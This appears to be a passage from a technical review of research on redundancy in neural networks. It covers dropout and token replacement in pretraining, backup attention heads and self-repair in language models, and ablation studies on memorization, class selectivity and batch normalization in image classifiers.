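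Replacing tokens with random ones may work better than masking them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, the loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. Masking 15% of the tokens lowered the minimum to 3.910, and replacing 15% lowered it to 3.841. The best mixture reached 3.805 by combining 5% replacement with some training on reversed text and on predicting tokens further ahead.

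However, replacement only slows overfitting. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a model with 134 million parameters on 32 passes over 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Without replacement, the model's loss rose by 2.83 from its lowest point, compared with 1.58 with replacement.

These methods alter the text but leave the network's components intact. They should favour models that use several clues in a passage, since any one clue may be missing or wrong. An output could then depend on more input tokens, and perhaps on more of the components that process them, but the network doesn't need backup copies of components that are never disabled in training. If developers handle repetition mainly through masking and weight decay, there is less reason to expect the kind of redundancy that dropout produces in small networks.

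It is hard to know which methods frontier developers have chosen. The list compiled by Xue and colleagues dates from 2023, before today's frontier models existed. Chai and Xiong mention that the team behind Baidu's ERNIE models uses "BPE-dropout" in large-scale pretraining. This method randomly varies how the same words are split into tokens, rather than silencing units as ordinary dropout does.

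### Dropout and reliance on single experts

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, come closest to measuring whether dropout makes language models redundant. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their experts. Repeating the training data harms these models more than ordinary ones. Among models that use about 80 million parameters per token, repeating the data 8 times did little harm to the ordinary version. The mixture-of-experts versions were harmed from 4 repetitions, and by 32 they performed worse than the ordinary model.

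Dropout on the output of each attention and MLP block, at rates up to 0.4, greatly reduced the harm from extreme repetition. High rates hurt performance when there was little repetition, which is consistent with the single-pass results. With strong enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models beat ordinary ones even at 64 repetitions, though no method matched training on entirely new text. Weight decay had almost no effect, but Jha and colleagues only tried values up to 0.4, well below most of the best settings that Xu and colleagues found.

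They then silenced one expert at a time in the trained models and measured how much the loss on withheld text increased. Repetition made single experts matter more. Going from 1 to 32 repetitions multiplied the typical increase in loss by 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in models with 128. Dropout reduced the typical increase at every level of repetition in models using about 200 million parameters per token.

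Jha and colleagues suggest that dropout forces a model to represent each feature in several ways, which would make single experts easier to replace. The result fits that account, but ablating a single expert would also do less damage if each expert contributed less and the attention heads contributed more. Ablating several experts together would help to separate the two explanations, because dropout should increase the excess damage only if the experts compensate for one another.

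## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla 7B

The idea that dropout causes backups in language models dates from 2022, when researchers removed three attention heads that seemed essential to a task and GPT-2 small barely got worse at it. In 2023, researchers found that the larger Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, compensates for damage in a similar way. Later experiments showed that much of this compensation happens without one component taking over from another.

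### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any that appears twice and give the one that remains. Only two names are serious candidates, so the right name's logit minus the other's is a good measure of performance. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this difference averaged 3.56 logits, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

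Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that John has appeared before, and others use that information to direct later heads' attention away from him. Three late heads, called name movers, then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. They are labeled 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9), 9.9 and 10.0. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

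Two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse. They also attend to Mary, but they lower the logit of the name.

### Eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar but carries no information about the right answer. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, other late heads were now contributing to the answer. They called eight of these backup name movers, choosing those that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group. Gong and colleagues later measured a larger fall for the same three heads, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (11%), so the exact figure depends on the set-up.

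The eight heads are a mixed group, and Wang and colleagues call the choice of heads arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to John. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. All heads in a layer work from the same input, so removing 9.6, 9.9 or the later head 10.0 cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. These two are minor contributors whose share became more visible after the removal. At most six heads could have changed their behaviour to compensate.

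Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup heads, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts. GPT-2 was trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1. But removing three whole heads, as the experiment did, is very different from ordinary dropout, which silences scattered units. They didn't test the idea on a model trained without dropout.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same design as Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. It was trained without any form of dropout, including versions that skip whole layers at random. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts with the ending missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

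For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues ablated every attention layer and MLP in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how this changed the direct effects of later layers on the model's top prediction. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

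The later MLPs also responded, but differently. Many of them normally lower the logit of the token that the attention layers promote, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less when an attention layer was removed. The made-up example below shows why the two responses are easy to confuse. In both rows, the ablated layer had been adding 2 to the correct token's logit.

| Response | Later layer before | Later layer after | Total before | Total after | Change |
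|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later attention takes over | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Later MLP suppresses less | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2 in both cases, so the later layer appears to offset 70% of the expected drop. The model has another source for the answer only in the first case. In the second, ablation removes both the component's contribution and the later layer's opposition to it.

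In the real model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. Compensation was incomplete on average for every attention layer after layer 13. It was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss the later layers restored.

The mix of responses also changed with depth. Later attention layers accounted for much more of the response when the ablated layer was early. By layer 22 the MLPs mattered more, and at layer 23 they produced almost the whole response. The most consistent compensation was therefore mostly reduced suppression, and ablations further from the output provide better evidence for backup.

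McGrath and colleagues refuted the claim that backup requires dropout, and they conclude that they have disproved the dropout hypothesis. But dropout may still have added to the backup in GPT-2 small, as the small-network experiments would lead us to expect. We can't tell how much by comparing the two studies, because they used different tasks and models of very different sizes, and one removed single heads while the other removed whole layers. The matched models that Liu and colleagues pretrained with and without dropout would be better for measuring dropout's effect.

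### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. In every family, the models partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers. The Pythia models were trained without dropout, so this is further evidence that self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

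The amount of repair varied a lot, even for the same head. Later components might do almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect, but this effect was not clearly related to the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain all this.

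### Repair by arithmetic

One of the mechanisms they identified is the normalization step described earlier, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the divisor is S in the intact model and S′ after ablation. If L is the original logit and d is the change in the head's direct effect, then with all later components held fixed

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · L + (S/S′) · d

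Suppose a token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, so d is −0.5. If removing the head makes S/S′ 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, which looks like 38% self-repair even though no other component has changed its output.

The division also magnifies the logits of competing tokens by the same factor, so it can't change which token comes first. Suppose the strongest competing token has a logit of 8, to which the head contributes nothing, and the margin in the intact model is 2. After ablation the logits are 9.69 and 8.16, and the margin is 1.53, compared with 1.5 without rescaling. Normalization has restored 38% of the lost logit but only 6% of the lost margin. A study that reports single logits will therefore tend to find more of this kind of repair than one that reports margins.

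Pythia's design isolates the effect. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer work in parallel from the same input, so only the normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens tested when the replacement came from other text, and on every token when the head was zeroed. Zeroing another last-layer head could raise the right token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

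Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% of a head's direct effect is an average over many layers. They capped each value between 0 and 100% because some were extreme. If 60% of a head's direct effect is recovered after ablation, and arithmetic accounts for 30% of the direct effect, then arithmetic would explain half of the apparent backup.

Softmax can produce a similar illusion inside a single head, because it makes the head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions that hold the same information. If an experimenter suppresses one, softmax moves its weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it can make an important attention score look irrelevant to gradient-based methods. This redundancy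 is between positions in the text, so we can infer little from it about whether the network has spare heads.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name. Predicting that an earlier word will repeat is often reasonable, but some components do it too readily. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to whichever earlier word the model is about to repeat and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

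In the indirect object task, the same behavior lowers the score of the right answer. The name movers copy "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond by suppressing it. When the name movers are removed, these two heads have much less to suppress, so they lower the score less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two heads account for 39% of the self-repair among later heads on this task.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name the name movers have already copied, but if the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and raise its logit. So on this task, most of the response from later heads came from heads other than the two suppression heads.

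Pythia-410M has both mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes successively removing ten of its retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression weakened, with almost no suppression left by the tenth removal. Reduced suppression can therefore offset only a limited amount of damage, because suppression can't fall below zero.

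### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. Gong and colleagues then developed a method for finding them, conditional co-ablation, which measures how much ablating each head changes the output, first with the name movers present and then with them removed. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. The measure uses the model's whole probability distribution, so it doesn't require the correct answer.

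They tested the method against the eight heads on the original list. It ranked a backup from the list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67%. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The test shares the list's weaknesses, including its two heads from layer 9.

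Gong and colleagues also found that after the name movers were removed, the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. An excess like this is expected when components compensate for each other.

In another test, they removed the name movers but held the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits. Holding the method's own top eight heads fixed lowered the margin by 0.90 logits, and holding random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, though with a wide spread.

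Normalization doesn't explain most of the growth in these backup heads' effect. With the normalization divisors frozen at their original values, the listed heads kept about 80% of that growth. Changes in the divisors had mostly been adding noise to the search. Freezing them shrank the growth of other heads more, so the method separated the two groups better and its score rose from 94% to 98%.

Evidence beyond the listed backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests on four kinds of heads, using the indirect object task for two kinds and repeated sequences for the other two. They compared the method's ranking with how much repair each head actually did. The two agreed better than chance in 11 of the tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

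### Do backups switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablation were already opposing the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition. On this account, the word "backup" is misleading, because it suggests a component that starts working only after another fails.

They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the signal in these neurons by degrees, where a deletion would have given them a single point. A strength λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured what each later component contributed to the margin. A component that switches on after a failure should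 stay level for a while and then rise, but most of the contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative γ, so their contribution rose as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted fairly well the results at two intermediate strengths. In GPT-2 small, the same pattern held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven had a negative γ.

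Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the four larger models, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues measured a margin and because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

These results are good evidence that compensation is gradual, which agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups contribute more as more name movers are removed. But a straight-line fit doesn't show whether a component can take over. Two components could both have a γ of −1 and still differ in this ability.

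| Value of "own" | Contribution in the intact model (λ = 1) | Contribution with the signal neutral (λ = 0) | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | It has stopped opposing the answer |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | It now supplies the answer |

The second component is a backup for the purposes of redundancy, even though it follows the line exactly. The backup name movers look more like this component, since their combined direct contribution was positive before the ablation and larger afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their 81 components for having weights that favoured or opposed words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for components in general.

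### Why backups might form without dropout

Without dropout, it is unclear why a network would develop backups, since nobody ablates a model in normal use and a component that only helps after an ablation looks like wasted capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break components. A network with a backup would lose less performance when this happened, so this "natural dropout" would favour redundancy.

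Some indirect evidence supports this. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked how models of several sizes performed the indirect object task during training. The heads doing a job could change, sometimes late in training, while the overall method stayed the same. So components do lose their roles, and others take them over. However, these changes might be harmless only because backups already existed, in which case they would result from redundancy rather than cause it.

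Redundancy may also come from the training text. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, point out that different parts of a passage often give independent clues to the same underlying fact, such as the passage's topic. Separate components could learn to detect separate clues. If the model's response levels off as evidence accumulates, losing one clue has little effect.

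To test this, they trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial data with similar surface statistics. A hidden variable linked the segments of each sequence in only one kind, and the Hydra effect was significantly stronger with that data. In larger experiments, the effect also appeared in a model trained on an artificial grammar and in OLMo-1B, trained on natural text, but not in a model trained on simple word-sequence statistics. This is fairly direct evidence that the training data influence the effect. The accompanying theorem seems too strong, though, because it predicts that ablating one of two such components won't lower the correct token's score at all on average, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was usually incomplete.

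Copy suppression can explain the apparent repair after an ablation without assuming that the model benefits from robustness. Lowering an overconfident guess improves ordinary predictions, and the repair is a side effect. Similar opposition between components may be very common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. This pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as pretraining went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in such a model would therefore also remove the next layer's correction, and the next layer would seem to have compensated.

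The two families without this pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout, which both designs include. If they are right, dropout reduces one source of apparent self-repair, the opposite of what one would expect from the dropout hypothesis. But two families are weak evidence, since they also differ from the rest in many other ways. Copy suppression, the other kind of opposition, shows the reverse difference. McDougall and colleagues found it weaker in Pythia, which had no dropout, than in GPT-2.

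The iterative refinement described earlier, in which a later head does a task only if no earlier one has done it, is the most promising explanation for heads that start copying the right name, which neither kind of opposition accounts for. On this view, backups are ordinary heads with functions of their own, not wasted capacity. Rushing and Nanda did see the backup name movers copying names on general text. They also gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy the name. But they point out that this amounts to ablating everything in between, so it adds little to the original ablation.

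Some heads seem to signal that a task is already done. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its own input, the head contributed less. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads behaved almost the same when the name was removed from the signal they received, so they must be responding to something else in the name movers' output. In Pythia-410M, at least part of that signal seems to travel indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that removing the retrieval heads entirely triggered the backup response, but blocking only their direct input to the backups didn't.

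Iterative refinement probably doesn't apply to every task. Rushing and Nanda noticed that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, didn't seem to be repaired. Tasks that need several heads to work in a fixed order are also hard to repeat later in the model, because few layers remain.

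## Image classifiers that generalize and image classifiers that memorize

Chinchilla 7B developed backups even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only source of redundancy. In image classifiers, redundancy may also depend on whether the network learns general patterns or memorizes its training examples. Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalized better lost less accuracy when units were removed. The correlation is strong, but later experiments suggest that spreading work across more units doesn't by itself make a network generalize.

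### The capacity argument

The activity of a layer with 100 units can be described as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues use "single direction" for either one of these axes or a line at an angle to them, which represents a weighted combination of several units. A network relies on a direction if ablating it lowers accuracy.

A network that memorizes a separate label for every training image has to store more information than one that learns a rule for producing the labels, so it should use more of its capacity, and therefore more directions. Removing a random direction is then more likely to remove one that the network uses.

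This argument also needs the assumption that the memorizing network keeps different labels in different units, while the units that carry the rule in the other network can substitute for each other. Suppose each network has 100 units, and the memorizing network uses 90 of them while the other uses 20. Removing ten units at random removes, on average, 9 of the 90 and 2 of the 20, a tenth of the working units in both cases. If the rule needed all 20 of its units, the second network would fail about 90% of the time.

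### Shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues tested the prediction on three kinds of network: one with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They shuffled labels to force memorization, as in their dropout experiment, but this time varied the proportion shuffled. They then plotted cumulative ablation curves for the training images.

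All the networks started close to 100% accuracy. Those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as the experimenters removed more units, although shuffling a larger fraction of the labels didn't always make the fall steeper. The experimenters removed units from only the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so the results for those networks don't cover the earlier layers.

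Removing units tests only the axes of the activation space. To test other directions, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to every unit in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, scaled to each unit's normal variation. Networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive to this noise.

Differences in margin are another possible explanation besides redundancy, because accuracy also depends on margins. If removing a fifth of the units lowers the margin by 1.5 logits in two networks, a prediction that had a margin of 3 logits stays the same, while one that had a margin of 1 logit changes. Memorized labels could have smaller margins even if no fewer units contribute to predicting them.

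### Networks with the same training images

Shuffled labels are an artificial way to make a network memorize, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five that generalized best were more robust to removals than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance.

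They also trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). The rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914. They then drew random samples of 48 combinations and, in each sample, picked the combination with the largest area. That combination was among the best five 83% of the time, and its test accuracy was on average one percentage point below the best. Since the curves use only training images, this would be a way to choose settings without holding out test data.

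As an MNIST network trained, the area began to fall once the test loss stopped following the training loss, which is when overfitting begins.

The learning rate is a possible confound in both sets of networks. Morcos and colleagues varied it in the 200 networks to get a wide range of generalization. A high learning rate makes training noisier, which could favour solutions that tolerate disturbance and, for separate reasons, solutions that generalize. The 200 networks fell into clusters that might correspond to different learning rates, but the correlation was still present within clusters, so the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. A cleaner test would vary only the starting weights and the order of the images.

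The area also depends on where a curve starts. If the networks trained with some of the 96 combinations couldn't fit even the training images, they would have low test accuracy and possibly a small area, however redundant they were.

### Spreading the work on purpose

A correlation can't show whether spreading the work helps a network generalize. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the spread directly in small networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. These networks showed grokking, which means they generalized long after they fit their training data.

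They measured the spread with an effective number of units, (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the size of unit j's outgoing weights. Four units of equal size count as four, while four units with sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 1.6. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective units out of 256 in the first hidden layer. The modified training gave every unit in that layer a learning signal of the same size, and the number rose to 254. Both versions learned the same method of addition.

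| | Ordinary training | Equal learning signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective units | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Tolerance of random removal (area under the curve) | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Units removed before accuracy falls below 50%, most damaging first | 23 | 61 |
| Fraction removable with accuracy above 90%, smallest outgoing weights first | 62% | 20% |

Spreading the work made the networks more robust but slightly less accurate on new examples. When Sager and colleagues produced the same spread by constraining the outgoing weights instead, tolerance of random removal was identical. So the spread seems to cause the robustness, which can increase without better generalization.

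The last two rows show the difference between redundancy and spare capacity. The ordinary network had much more spare capacity, since it could lose 62% of its units if the experimenters chose the right ones, but it was less tolerant of random removal. Morcos and colleagues removed units only in random order, so their results don't distinguish the two properties. Removing units from most to least important, and then in the reverse order, would help show which property made their better networks robust.

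The addition networks also support the first step of the capacity argument. When they had just memorized the training set, their outgoing weights were almost perfectly even. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number of units had fallen to between 59% and 67% of the layer. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla describe a similar change on another small mathematical task in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), where a sparse group of units that generalized well replaced a dense group that generalized poorly. Generalizing may therefore free up units, in which case spare capacity could explain some of the robustness that Morcos and colleagues found.

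Unlike these tasks, image recognition has no exact solution. In an MNIST network, Sager and colleagues found that the outgoing weights were already 99% after ordinary training, so their modification had nothing to change. The evidence that robustness can change separately from performance is weaker for image classifiers. *AL2* (2020) tested a training loss that penalizes activations and found that it increased the area under the ablation curve even during a period of training when it hardly affected performance.

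### Class selectivity

If good networks rely little on single units, it is unclear what to make of units that respond to one recognizable thing. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity as

(μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and μrest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

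Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured the increase in test loss. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although the early layers produced most of this relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more damaging than removing others. The researchers suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be a misleading way to understand a network.

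### Damage that average accuracy hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to particular classes. They studied AlexNet and ResNet18, two convolutional networks, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 types of scene. One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

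With 365 classes of equal size, a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.14 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by that much. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

The drop in accuracy for the worst-affected of the 365 classes is partly due to chance, since each class has only 200 test images. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the activity space and removed one coordinate at a time. This damaged the worst-affected class less than removing actual units did, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

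Removing a more selective unit did more damage to the worst-affected class but less damage overall. Using selectivity alone, a simple classifier correctly predicted which class a unit's removal would harm most 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing among 365 classes.

These results suggest less redundancy than average accuracy does, but still some. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, so several units contribute to recognizing a typical class. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference.

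In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. They then took one image at a time and removed the units most important to it until the network's prediction for that image changed. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. After the removals, accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 points higher when the image was mislabelled than when it was correctly labelled.

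This is some evidence for the capacity argument's assumption that memorized labels depend on a few dedicated units while general answers depend on more. The search may exaggerate the difference, though, because it favoured units whose removal would hurt classification of the chosen image but not of others. Such units are probably harder to find for an ordinary image, which shares its features with many others.

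Maini and colleagues also showed that the way a network is trained can control where in the network memorization happens. They kept some units always on and gave each training image a few extra units that were on only when that image appeared. When they switched off all the extra units after training, accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. With ordinary dropout, the network still fit almost all of the wrong labels.

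### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether it had to learn selective units. It can also miss the importance of selectivity if several units share the same preference. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by adding a term to the training objective that could reward or penalize average selectivity.

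In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as in ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest it cut accuracy to about 25%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by 95% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

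The penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had reduced their selectivity too. So these networks don't need much class selectivity in single units or in combinations. But low selectivity doesn't imply redundancy, because a unit that responds to every class may still carry information that no other unit has.

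Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why selective units appear at all if a network can do without them. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs, then fell in all but the last group of layers. Penalizing selectivity from the start harmed final accuracy, but penalizing it from the fifth epoch made little difference. Selective units in the early and middle layers therefore seem to be left over from a stage when training depended on them. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones.

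Researchers can also measure how narrowly neurons respond in language models, even though these models don't sort their inputs into a fixed set of classes. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with close matches in independently trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters. In larger models, these shared neurons were more selective but made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones. Dravid and colleagues measured neurons' responses, not the damage caused by ablating them, and the image experiments are a good reason not to infer one from the other.

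### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, a standard technique for speeding up training, rescales each unit's activations to have the same average and spread across a batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and offset. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalization and four without. The networks with it were much more robust to random removals, and their units were less class-selective but carried more information about the classes in total.

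Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in AlexNet. After they added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers, removing a single unit did less damage to the worst-affected class, and the intact network was about as accurate as before. Dropping out half of the units in the last convolutional layer during training spread the information in that layer even more, but it lowered accuracy by 2% and made the units in the previous layer more important to particular classes.

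Batch normalization probably has this effect because rescaling makes it harder for a few units to dominate a layer. It may also keep more units in use, since the networks without it contained units that never became active. Consistent with this explanation, the effective number of units in the first hidden layer of Sager and colleagues' small networks was 81% of the total with batch normalization and 43% to 60% without it.

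The effect may not carry over to language models, because transformers usually normalize across all the units at one token position instead of normalizing each unit across examples. With layer normalization, which works this way, the corresponding figure was only 36%. Sager and colleagues trace the low figure to weight decay, which shrank the learned scale of some units until they did almost nothing.

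### Evidence from transformers

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have compared many matched transformers in the same way. The closest test is in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues trained an image transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. They then ranked directions in its MLP weights by how strongly the loss depended on them, averaged over many images, so that directions shared by many images rank above those that matter only to a few.

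Removing the low-ranking directions from the first and last layers cut the share of random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network now gave the true label for most of the randomly labeled images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A similar edit to OLMo-2 7B, a language model, reduced exact recitation of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Performance on logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of its original level, but performance on arithmetic-heavy mathematics fell to between 66% and 74%.

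General abilities can therefore survive a removal that destroys memorized answers. But Merullo and colleagues chose what to remove, and they edited weights instead of ablating units, so their experiment didn't test Morcos and colleagues' claim about random removals.

Two studies of language models support the same conclusion. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) bypassed one attention block at a time. This impaired word-for-word recitation more than reasoning, especially when the bypassed block was late in the model. The study didn't bypass several blocks together, so it can't show how much other blocks compensated. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) disrupted memorized passages in the Pythia models by intervening on a small set of parameters,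 mostly in the lower layers.

However, a single transformer can both memorize and generalize. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image transformer that was trained only on correct labels. Its internal features still distinguished individual training images well enough for one extra layer to learn arbitrary labels for about 70% of them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that transformers trained on data with some wrong answers memorized those answers using the same intermediate steps they used for general reasoning. To test the 2018 claim in language models, it would therefore be better to compare memorized and general outputs within one model, as Maini and colleagues did with images, than to compare whole models.

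## Wider networks: copied units or new features

Learning a general rule seems to leave a network with units it doesn't need, and widening the network on the same task should leave it with more. The extra units could do nothing, copy other units, or represent features that a narrower network has no room for. Some small image classifiers develop copies, but only when they are large relative to their training data. In language models, most of the evidence suggests that the extra units represent new features.

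### Why copies can help an undamaged network

Copied units can average out noise, so they can be useful even in a network that never loses any units. "Noise" here means the part of a unit's response unrelated to the signal it carries, such as leftovers from its random starting weights, since a trained network doesn't behave randomly when it runs.

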